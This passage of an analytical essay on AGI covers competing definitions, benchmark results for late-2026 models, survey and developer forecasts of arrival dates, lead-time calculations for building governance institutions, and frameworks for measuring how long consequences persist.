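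Legg, who contributed to the DeepMind scale, also uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can, but does not need the abilities of a great scientist or composer. His recent forecast was for this lower standard (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes much, but not all, of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions.

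Hendrycks and colleagues took their method from tests of human intelligence. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on such tests, and divided cognition into ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
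- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics, nine points for general knowledge and none for storing long-term memories.

The total hides how uneven these results are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that simple averaging lets exceptional performance in one domain conceal a complete absence of ability in another. The choice of average makes an enormous difference. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores as fractions of full marks, Hendrycks and colleagues in effect calculate

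(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10.

A geometric mean would multiply the ten fractions and take the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce the whole score to zero, as it would for GPT-5, which now scores 57 percent. The arithmetic and geometric means both give 100 percent only when every domain has full marks, so choosing between them affects how close a model appears to be to AGI but not whether it qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 percent overall but lacking long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains.

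They also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that their examples are specific to English. A perfect score would require mastering all ten domains, which is more than most college graduates could do. People can grade the tasks by hand, so two careful graders might give the same model different scores.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten abilities, but not the same ten. Theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking), and they would measure speed separately. They propose giving the same unpublished tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system's profile would then show what share of these adults it outperforms in each ability. The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical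 systems and does not score any real ones. The main obstacle is a lack of good tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

### A late-2026 model under four definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much the definition matters. Some of the most discussed evidence about it comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in the series that François Chollet began. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so the test puts systems in unfamiliar environments without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, people scored 100 percent and leading models scored less than 1 percent, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026).

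Eight months later Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79 percent, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

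Burnell and colleagues explain that such differences arise because measured intelligence depends partly on the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software people now use with a model. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. By that reasoning, the adapted score is the better guide if Astra's users get the same setup. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

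| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI: human-level performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks | Yes | It matches or exceeds people at many kinds of task, and the definition has no fixed list |
| AGI: the abilities of a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Not yet knowable | There is no published score for Astra |
| Superintelligence: Bostrom's definition | No | It does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains |
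| Transformative AI: Karnofsky's definition | Not yet knowable | Its full effects on society are still to come |

The first answer is easy because the definition is loose. GPT-5 already had full marks in two of the ten domains and nearly full marks in a third, and Astra is a much stronger model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reached a similar result for the AI of 2024 and 2025, finding that definitions based on performance could support the claim that AGI had arrived if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The person making the claim usually chooses the tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, for example, announces the arrival of AGI according to criteria that Forrester itself wrote in 2025.

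Even a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not meet the second definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under reasoning about new problems, which is only one of their ten domains. Their project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for Astra. Long-term memory is the most important unknown, because GPT-5 scored zero on it and Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept a very large working memory as a substitute. Anyone with access to Astra could run the tests, so this uncertainty is fairly easy to remove.

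Astra is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Its best ARC-AGI-3 result only matches human performance, and without the adapted setup it does worse than people. Bostrom's definition allows minor exceptions, but learning how an unfamiliar environment works is too basic a skill to count as one. A system may be far better than people at mathematics or programming and still not meet a definition that covers virtually every domain.

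Whether Astra is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense depends on how people use it and what effects that has, so testing cannot answer the question. Historians may argue for decades about how much of the change one model caused. Perhaps no single model will ever qualify, even if AI as a whole transforms society.

A government that planned to act once AGI arrived would already be late under the first definition, and under the second it would not know whether to start. It also could not learn from any of the four answers whether Astra could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

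### Is AGI a usable concept?

Aguilera Briones argues that better evidence about AI will not be enough to end the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, such as art and democracy, as "essentially contested". Competent speakers disagree about them endlessly because calling something a democracy is partly praise, and people value different things. Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in the term "general intelligence": it expresses approval, it covers many different abilities, new cases can change how people use it, and people who disagree about its meaning know that others use it differently. Gallie also thought that the people who disagree must share an example they all accept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition.

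The rival definitions of AGI measure different things. Aguilera Briones sorts them by whether they count performance on tasks, the replacement of workers, position on a scale of levels, a profile of mental abilities or the efficiency of learning. A sixth position denies that any single definition is possible or desirable. Evidence can still change the conclusion under each definition. Aguilera Briones concluded that the learning-based definition did not support claims that AGI had arrived, partly because the best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. Astra has since scored 95.8 percent on it, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. That removes much of the earlier reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but it is little evidence of arrival for someone who defines AGI by the replacement of workers.

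*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreement on which tasks to compare. The objection is strong when the term is left undefined, but weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify a well-educated adult and ten domains, and against Burnell and colleagues, who say how to choose the people for comparison.

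Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that people seem good at chess only because they compare themselves with other people, and that even Magnus Carlsen plays badly compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

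One proposal would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to do better than humans at anything important that humans can do, and could also learn to do things humans cannot. The proposal has some appeal because speed of learning is easier to measure than performance on an endless list of tasks. But people would still have to agree on what is important, which is much the same problem as agreeing on which tasks count for AGI. For governance, it also makes little difference whether human intelligence deserves to be called general, because a machine that could do everything humans can do would raise the same concerns whatever it was called.

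Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term harms research. Sharing a word leads people to assume they agree about the goal when they do not. Vague goals also lead to experiments that cannot fail, and the promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. They think a definition based on economic value reduces complex scientific and social questions to purely economic measures. They recommend replacing the single grand goal with many specific ones, and they want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

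Commercial interests are another reason to be careful with the term. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions "political instruments" because they draw attention to what a company does well and help to justify its business model. They report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing the coding ability of Anthropic's model, Claude. The suggestion may be reasonable under a definition that gives great weight to coding, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a definition because it sells Claude to programmers.

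Maas had already given a reason in 2023 to keep the term "AGI": several leading developers say they intend to build it, and the public should be able to debate that aim and hold them to account for it. This holds even if the term is vague and the developers turn out to be wrong about what they can achieve. Governments make environmental policy even though "the environment" also has unclear boundaries.

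This is a good answer to people who want to remove AGI from public debate, and it is compatible with most of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend for research. It is less useful to anyone who has to write a rule. A legislature can ask OpenAI why it wants to build systems that outperform people at most valuable work, and whether the public agrees, without deciding exactly when a system would count as AGI. But if it wants a rule to take effect when AGI arrives, it must choose a definition and appoint someone other than the developer to apply it.

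## When such systems might arrive, and whether the date matters

Concerns about AGI are distant only if AGI is far away. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2028 to the next century. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events.

### The largest survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. A journal published the final version in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 each. Of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The invitation was vague about the subject so that people's opinions about the future of AI would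 have less effect on who answered.

Two of the questions were about machines that outperform people at everything. For one, 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the other, 774 respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

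The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. In the team's 2022 survey, about a year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164, or 13 and 48 years later. The new answers also gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation of labor by 2037.

These dates depend on how the team asked the questions and processed the answers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and 2047 is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. The form of the question also made a large difference. Half of the respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, and their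 answers put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2057, 34 years away. The other half were given probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put it at 2040, 17 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

### Why the two answers differ by 69 years

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation of labor should then become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents put it 69 years later. Earlier surveys found similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose average forecast reached a 50 percent chance of full automation after 122 years, about 77 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. In a 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

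Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap if respondents expected a war or some other disaster to hold research back for decades. Respondents also answered the question about labor just after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made full automation seem further away. (The largest group of answers named computer and mathematical jobs, an area in which AI has since advanced especially fast.) Some respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have estimated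 when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction to ignore this.

That last possibility has already led to a mistake in a 2026 review for the research organization RAND, in which Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question explicitly excluded adoption, so the 69-year gap is not good evidence that the researchers expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

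Measuring the disagreement in years also makes it look larger than it is. The combined forecast for full automation rises from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, or about half a percentage point per year. At that rate, lowering every probability by ten points would delay the 50 percent date by roughly twenty years. The respondents were more doubtful about occupations than about tasks, but a moderate difference in doubt can produce a gap of decades.

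### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

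The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and even odds only in the later 2050s. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though the newer question leaves out physical work. The two surveys used different panels and definitions, so the later date does not show that experts have become more cautious, but it also does not show a continued move toward earlier dates.

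At least one shorter-term forecast soon looked too cautious. In the 2026 survey, the experts also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result makes it harder to use the surveys as a reason to assume there is plenty of time, but it does not show that forecasts for every human task are too cautious. Programming may be unusual because computers can check much of the work.

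Sarma and colleagues compare surveys with three other methods:

| Method | Example | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 | Answers change with the wording, and knowing AI is different from being good at forecasting |
| Prediction platforms | The median on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 | The event must be easy to verify, so it is usually easier to achieve than AGI |
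| Models based on computing power | A 2020 model gave about 2050, and newer data moved it to around 2030 | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
| Extending trends | The length of tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Trends can break, and test scores may not measure general intelligence |

They consider the general movement toward earlier dates a strong signal and any particular date a weak one. But the movement may be weaker evidence than it looks. They describe the methods as independent, yet note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. They also cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found no way to distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

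Individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. According to FutureSearch, he and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved their dates earlier again in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" as mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months before. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, and it could come well before AGI. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update.

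### What the developers expect

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has kept almost the same forecast for fifteen years. In 2011 he estimated on his blog that there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that estimate for minimal AGI and thought it premature to announce that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional as well as typical human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

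Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has changed his estimate much more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in two to three years by October. The latest date in his range moved from about 2035 to 2029 in ten months. He has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI seriously, which is a reason not to read his words purely as a forecast.

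In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, agrees with the slower forecast that Hassabis gave in January and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade. Hassabis said in January that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, and that existing systems were nowhere near this. Proving more known conjectures would not settle the dispute, because Hassabis's January standard also requires coming up with important new conjectures and theories.

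AI's ability to do AI research can be observed more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that, but it covers only one company, relies on ratings by the company's own models, and measures work that Claude "led", which may not mean "substantially automated". Automating research also does not guarantee faster progress, since companies may need the extra help just to maintain their current pace.

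### Three dates instead of one

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. In the first, a system with the relevant capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it widely in products and at work. In the third, it begins to have large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs or international security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

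*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts a long delay between the first stage and the third. Factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. AI faces similar obstacles, because businesses have to reorganize, regulators have to approve new uses, and physical work requires robots and factories. Someone can expect AGI soon and still accept this argument. In 2024 Legg thought AGI might exist within years but that practical deployment was "decades away", partly because of cost and immature robotics (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024).

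Some evidence supports this view. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Researchers in Denmark found hardly any effect of AI on the labor market up to early 2024. Both studies involved much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Economists would also expect small early effects even from a technology that later transforms the economy, because companies must first spend time and money learning to use it.

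People who expect faster change reply that software spreads more quickly than electric motors did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They also argue that sufficiently capable AI could help solve the problems that delay its own adoption, which electricity could not do. This is possible, but there is no historical case to test it against.

The argument for slow diffusion is strongest for jobs and economic growth, which depend on what millions of businesses do. It is weaker for dangers that require only one system and a few people. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would be dangerous as soon as that person had access to it, even if few businesses used it. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly point out that practical barriers also affect whether attackers can exploit a new capability, but these barriers may be much lower than those to rebuilding an economy.

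### Etzioni against Bostrom

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who wanted policymakers to concentrate on short-term concerns, tried to use experts' predictions of when superintelligence would arrive to show that it was not a threat. That March, AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and argued that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

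Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of his respondents saw a substantial chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Etzioni's results on timing did not contradict Bostrom's, since most of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Russell, who was worried about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

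Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict when one would come. He argued that a superintelligence could have extremely bad consequences and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

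Etzioni responded in November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the argument about imminence, and said only that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

Dafoe and Russell's reply shows that a late arrival date is not evidence of safety. If a superintelligence would be dangerous in 2030, it could be just as dangerous in 2070, and its effects could last just as long. But the reply does not show that people in 2016 needed to start work immediately. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that his real disagreement with Bostrom was about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time.

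The comparison with climate change does not settle this either. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay makes later warming worse, even if most of the damage is decades away. A year without research on superintelligence adds to the danger only if it leaves too little time to finish that research. Dafoe and Russell did not estimate how long the research would take, and without an estimate nobody can say whether 25 years is enough.

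### How lead time changes the calculation

The years needed to prepare, or lead time, can be compared directly with the chance of arrival. Suppose that AGI has a constant chance *p* of arriving in any given year, as long as it has not already arrived, and that an institution to govern it takes *n* years to build. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the institution comes too late is

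1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If such systems have a 5 percent chance of arriving each year and an institution takes eight years to build, the chance that they arrive before it is ready is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. Waiting five years to start would mean the institution was ready in 13 years, and would raise that chance to 49 percent. An official who looked only at the median arrival date, about 14 years away, might still conclude that there were nearly six years to spare.

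| Yearly chance of arrival | Even odds reached after | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 34 years | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 34 percent | 49 percent |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 57 percent | 75 percent |

The 2023 survey's median date for AGI is 2047, 21 years from now. By the same method, assuming a constant yearly chance, that implies a 23 percent chance that AGI arrives within eight years. A slow institution may therefore have too little time to prepare, even though the median date is two decades away.

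The yearly chance is unlikely to be constant. If it starts low and rises as the technology improves, the risk in the next eight years is smaller for the same median date. The calculation also assumes that the institution becomes useless as soon as AGI arrives, which is too strict when the effects take time to appear. If serious effects began three years after AGI arrived, the institution would be too late only if AGI arrived within five years. With a 5 percent yearly chance, the risk would then fall from 34 to 23 percent. Slow diffusion gives governments more time to prepare for unemployment, but not for dangers that begin in the laboratory.

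The harm from being late also does not always justify an early start. In the 5 percent case, starting now instead of in five years reduces the chance of being late by 15 percentage points. If the institution would otherwise work equally well, the early start is worthwhile when its extra cost is less than 15 percent of the loss from being late.

### Acting early with little knowledge

An institution built early may not work equally well, because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change later. The University of Cambridge essay adds that mistakes become harder to correct as AI spreads into more important parts of society.

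The calculation can also account for the dilemma. Suppose an institution designed now has a 60 percent chance of suiting the AI that eventually arrives, while one designed in five years, with better knowledge, has a 90 percent chance. If the AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year and either institution takes eight years to build, the early one has a 40 percent chance (0.66 × 0.60) of being both ready in time and suitable. The later one has a 46 percent chance (0.51 × 0.90), so waiting is better. If the early design had a 75 percent chance of being suitable, its overall chance would be 50 percent, and starting now would be better. More generally, waiting five years makes sense only if it multiplies the chance of a suitable design by more than 1/0.95⁵, or about 1.3. The construction time doesn't affect this threshold because it is the same in both cases.

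These invented numbers show that a short lead time and an early start are not always enough to justify action. They are also based on the assumption that nobody can change the institution once work has begun. If its staff can revise the plan as they learn, the government gets most of the benefit of an early start without having to know everything in advance.

Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this. They distinguish policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular schedule. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume an early date, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which assumes a later one.

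They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to a system's capabilities before its developer releases it, and should assume the earlier plausible dates. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for workers can respond to changes in employment and wages, but governments need to create the benefit systems and retraining programs beforehand because these take years to set up. Sarma and colleagues advise against making any of these policies fully automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

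Preparing too much or too early can also do harm. Rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, make open-source development harder and discourage useful research. This harm is hard to see because nobody can count inventions that people never tried to make. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify spending, it can justify almost any amount.

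If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the whole period that the Cambridge essay recommended studying, five to fifteen years ahead, will come after it. An institution begun today that takes eight years to set up would open in 2034, at least five years after AGI. Governments that take this possibility seriously need some measures they can complete in months, such as giving existing testing agencies access to the most capable models before release.

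## How to measure how long a consequence lasts

The date an AI system arrives limits when its consequences can begin, but not how long they can last. Most work on measuring duration comes from philosophers interested in longtermism, who want to know whether anything people do now could still matter in thousands of years. People who reject longtermism can also use their methods, which work for shorter periods, such as the few generations a surveillance state might last.

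### The far future and persistence

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that do most for the far future. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, they define the far future as everything from about 100 years after the decision. In an earlier draft with the same title, they suggested "100 or even 1000 years".

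Persistence is how long a state of affairs lasts, measured from when that state begins, whereas the far future is measured from the time of the decision. A law that takes effect tomorrow and stays in force for 99 years would end before the far future begins, although several generations would live under it.

Greaves and MacAskill also need persistence to answer what they call the "washing-out hypothesis", which holds that the expected effects of an action fade so quickly that the near-term ones matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions. To find exceptions, they look for persistent states, which are much like the attractor states in *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*. If the world might soon enter one of two such states, and people can make the better one more likely, the effects of their choice will not wash out quickly. Human extinction is the clearest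 example of a persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. They also include some futures controlled by a superintelligence.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

A state can last for centuries and still owe little to the event that started it, because it might have come about anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, therefore divide the value of an event's effect into three factors:

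- **Significance:** the average value per year of the extra time for which the state exists because of the event
- **Persistence:** how long the state exists in total, given the event
- **Contingency:** the share of that total time that depends on the event

If the state exists for a total time *T* and contributes a total value *V*, and the event is responsible for Δ*T* of the time and Δ*V* of the value, then

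(Δ*V* / Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T* / *T*) = Δ*V*.

In their worked example, a state would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would exist in the second and third periods anyway, and the event makes it exist in the first and fourth as well. Its persistence is 4 because it lasts four periods, and its contingency is one half because two of those four depend on the event. Its significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event adds. Multiplying the three gives 9, the sum of 1 and 8.

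The definitions are slightly awkward because significance depends on what would have happened otherwise, as the example shows. MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative in which significance is the state's average value while it exists (15/4 in the example) and contingency is the share of its value, rather than of its time, that depends on the event (9/15). The product is still 9. They do not insist on either version and recommend the framework mainly for rough estimates, where options may differ by many orders of magnitude.

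When persistence and contingency are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a state is worth one unit a year. There is a 50 percent chance that it lasts 10 years and depends entirely on the event, and a 50 percent chance that it lasts 1,000 years and would have existed anyway. Its average persistence is 505 years and its average contingency is one half, so multiplying the averages gives the event an expected contribution of about 250 units. The true figure is 5, because the event adds 10 units in the first case and nothing in the second. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining contingency under uncertainty as the expected extra time divided by the expected total time, which here is 5/505, or about 1 percent.

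### Changes to a curve of value over time

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord starts with the whole future instead of a single state. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The value of an action is the difference between the area with the action and the area without it. This method requires that people can add up value and assign each part of it to a particular time, but it does not require any one theory of what is valuable.

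Ord describes four simple changes to the curve. An advancement moves the curve earlier, so humanity reaches every later stage the same amount of time sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve, so progress is permanently faster. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage.

To see how they differ, suppose that humanity will last another 1,000 years, and that its value will rise steadily from 1 unit a year now to 5 at the end. The table compares this with a future that lasts twice as long but has the same starting and final values. In both cases the end date is fixed.

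| Permanent change | Added value if humanity lasts 1,000 years | Added value if humanity lasts 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 4 | 4 |
| Speed-up of 1 percent | about 20 | about 40 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 10 | 20 |
| Enhancement of 1 percent | 30 | 60 |

The advancement is permanent, but it is worth no more in the longer future than in the shorter one. In effect, it replaces one year at today's value with one more year at the final value, so it adds roughly the difference between them. The total value of a permanent change therefore doesn't always grow with the length of the future.

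The results also depend on what ends the curve. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* points out that humanity's future must end somehow, perhaps when the sun burns out or in a catastrophe of humanity's own making. Faster progress would not change when the sun burns out, but it might make a technological catastrophe happen sooner. If the end moves earlier along with everything else, the one-year advancement in the example loses 1 unit instead of adding 4, and the speed-up loses about 30.

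Most changes are temporary. Ord suggests representing them with a curve that starts at full strength and falls over time, or more simply with a fixed period after which the effect vanishes. He would call a change "lasting" if it continued for at least a tenth of humanity's future. This is a far stricter standard than lasting for generations. If humanity's future were a million years long, a lasting change would have to continue for at least 100,000 years.

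### A constant chance of ending

The simplest decay curve comes from assuming that a state has a constant yearly rate *r* of ending. Divide each year into *n* equal parts, so that the chance of ending in any one part is *r*/*n*. The chance that the state survives for *T* years is (1 − *r*/*n*)^(*nT*), which approaches

*e*^(−*rT*)

as the parts become smaller. The average duration is the area under this curve from zero to infinity, which is 1/*r* years.

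At a rate of 10 percent a year, a state lasts 10 years on average and has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a century. At 1 percent, it lasts 100 years on average and has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. That chance is below half because a few very durable states raise the average, while half end within 69 years. At 0.1 percent, it lasts 1,000 years on average and has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century.

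The state's value can now be added up. If it is worth a constant *v* for each year it exists, its expected total value is *v*/*r*. Economists often also discount later benefits, counting them for less the further off they are. With a yearly discount rate *d* (no longer a duration, as it was earlier), a benefit in year *t* counts for only *e*^(−*dt*) of its full value, and the total becomes

*v* / (*r* + *d*).

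| Yearly rate of ending | Average duration | Total value without discounting | Total value at a 3 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 years | 10*v* | 7.7*v* |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 100*v* | 25*v* |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 1,000*v* | 32.3*v* |
| 0 | Forever | No limit | 33.3*v* |

Cutting the rate of ending from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the total by ten without discounting, but raises it by only 29 percent with a discount rate of, say, 3 percent. Any discount rate well above *r* has a similar effect. At 3 percent, a dictatorship that lasts ten centuries on average counts as only slightly worse than one that lasts a century on average, and even a permanent one counts as only a third worse.

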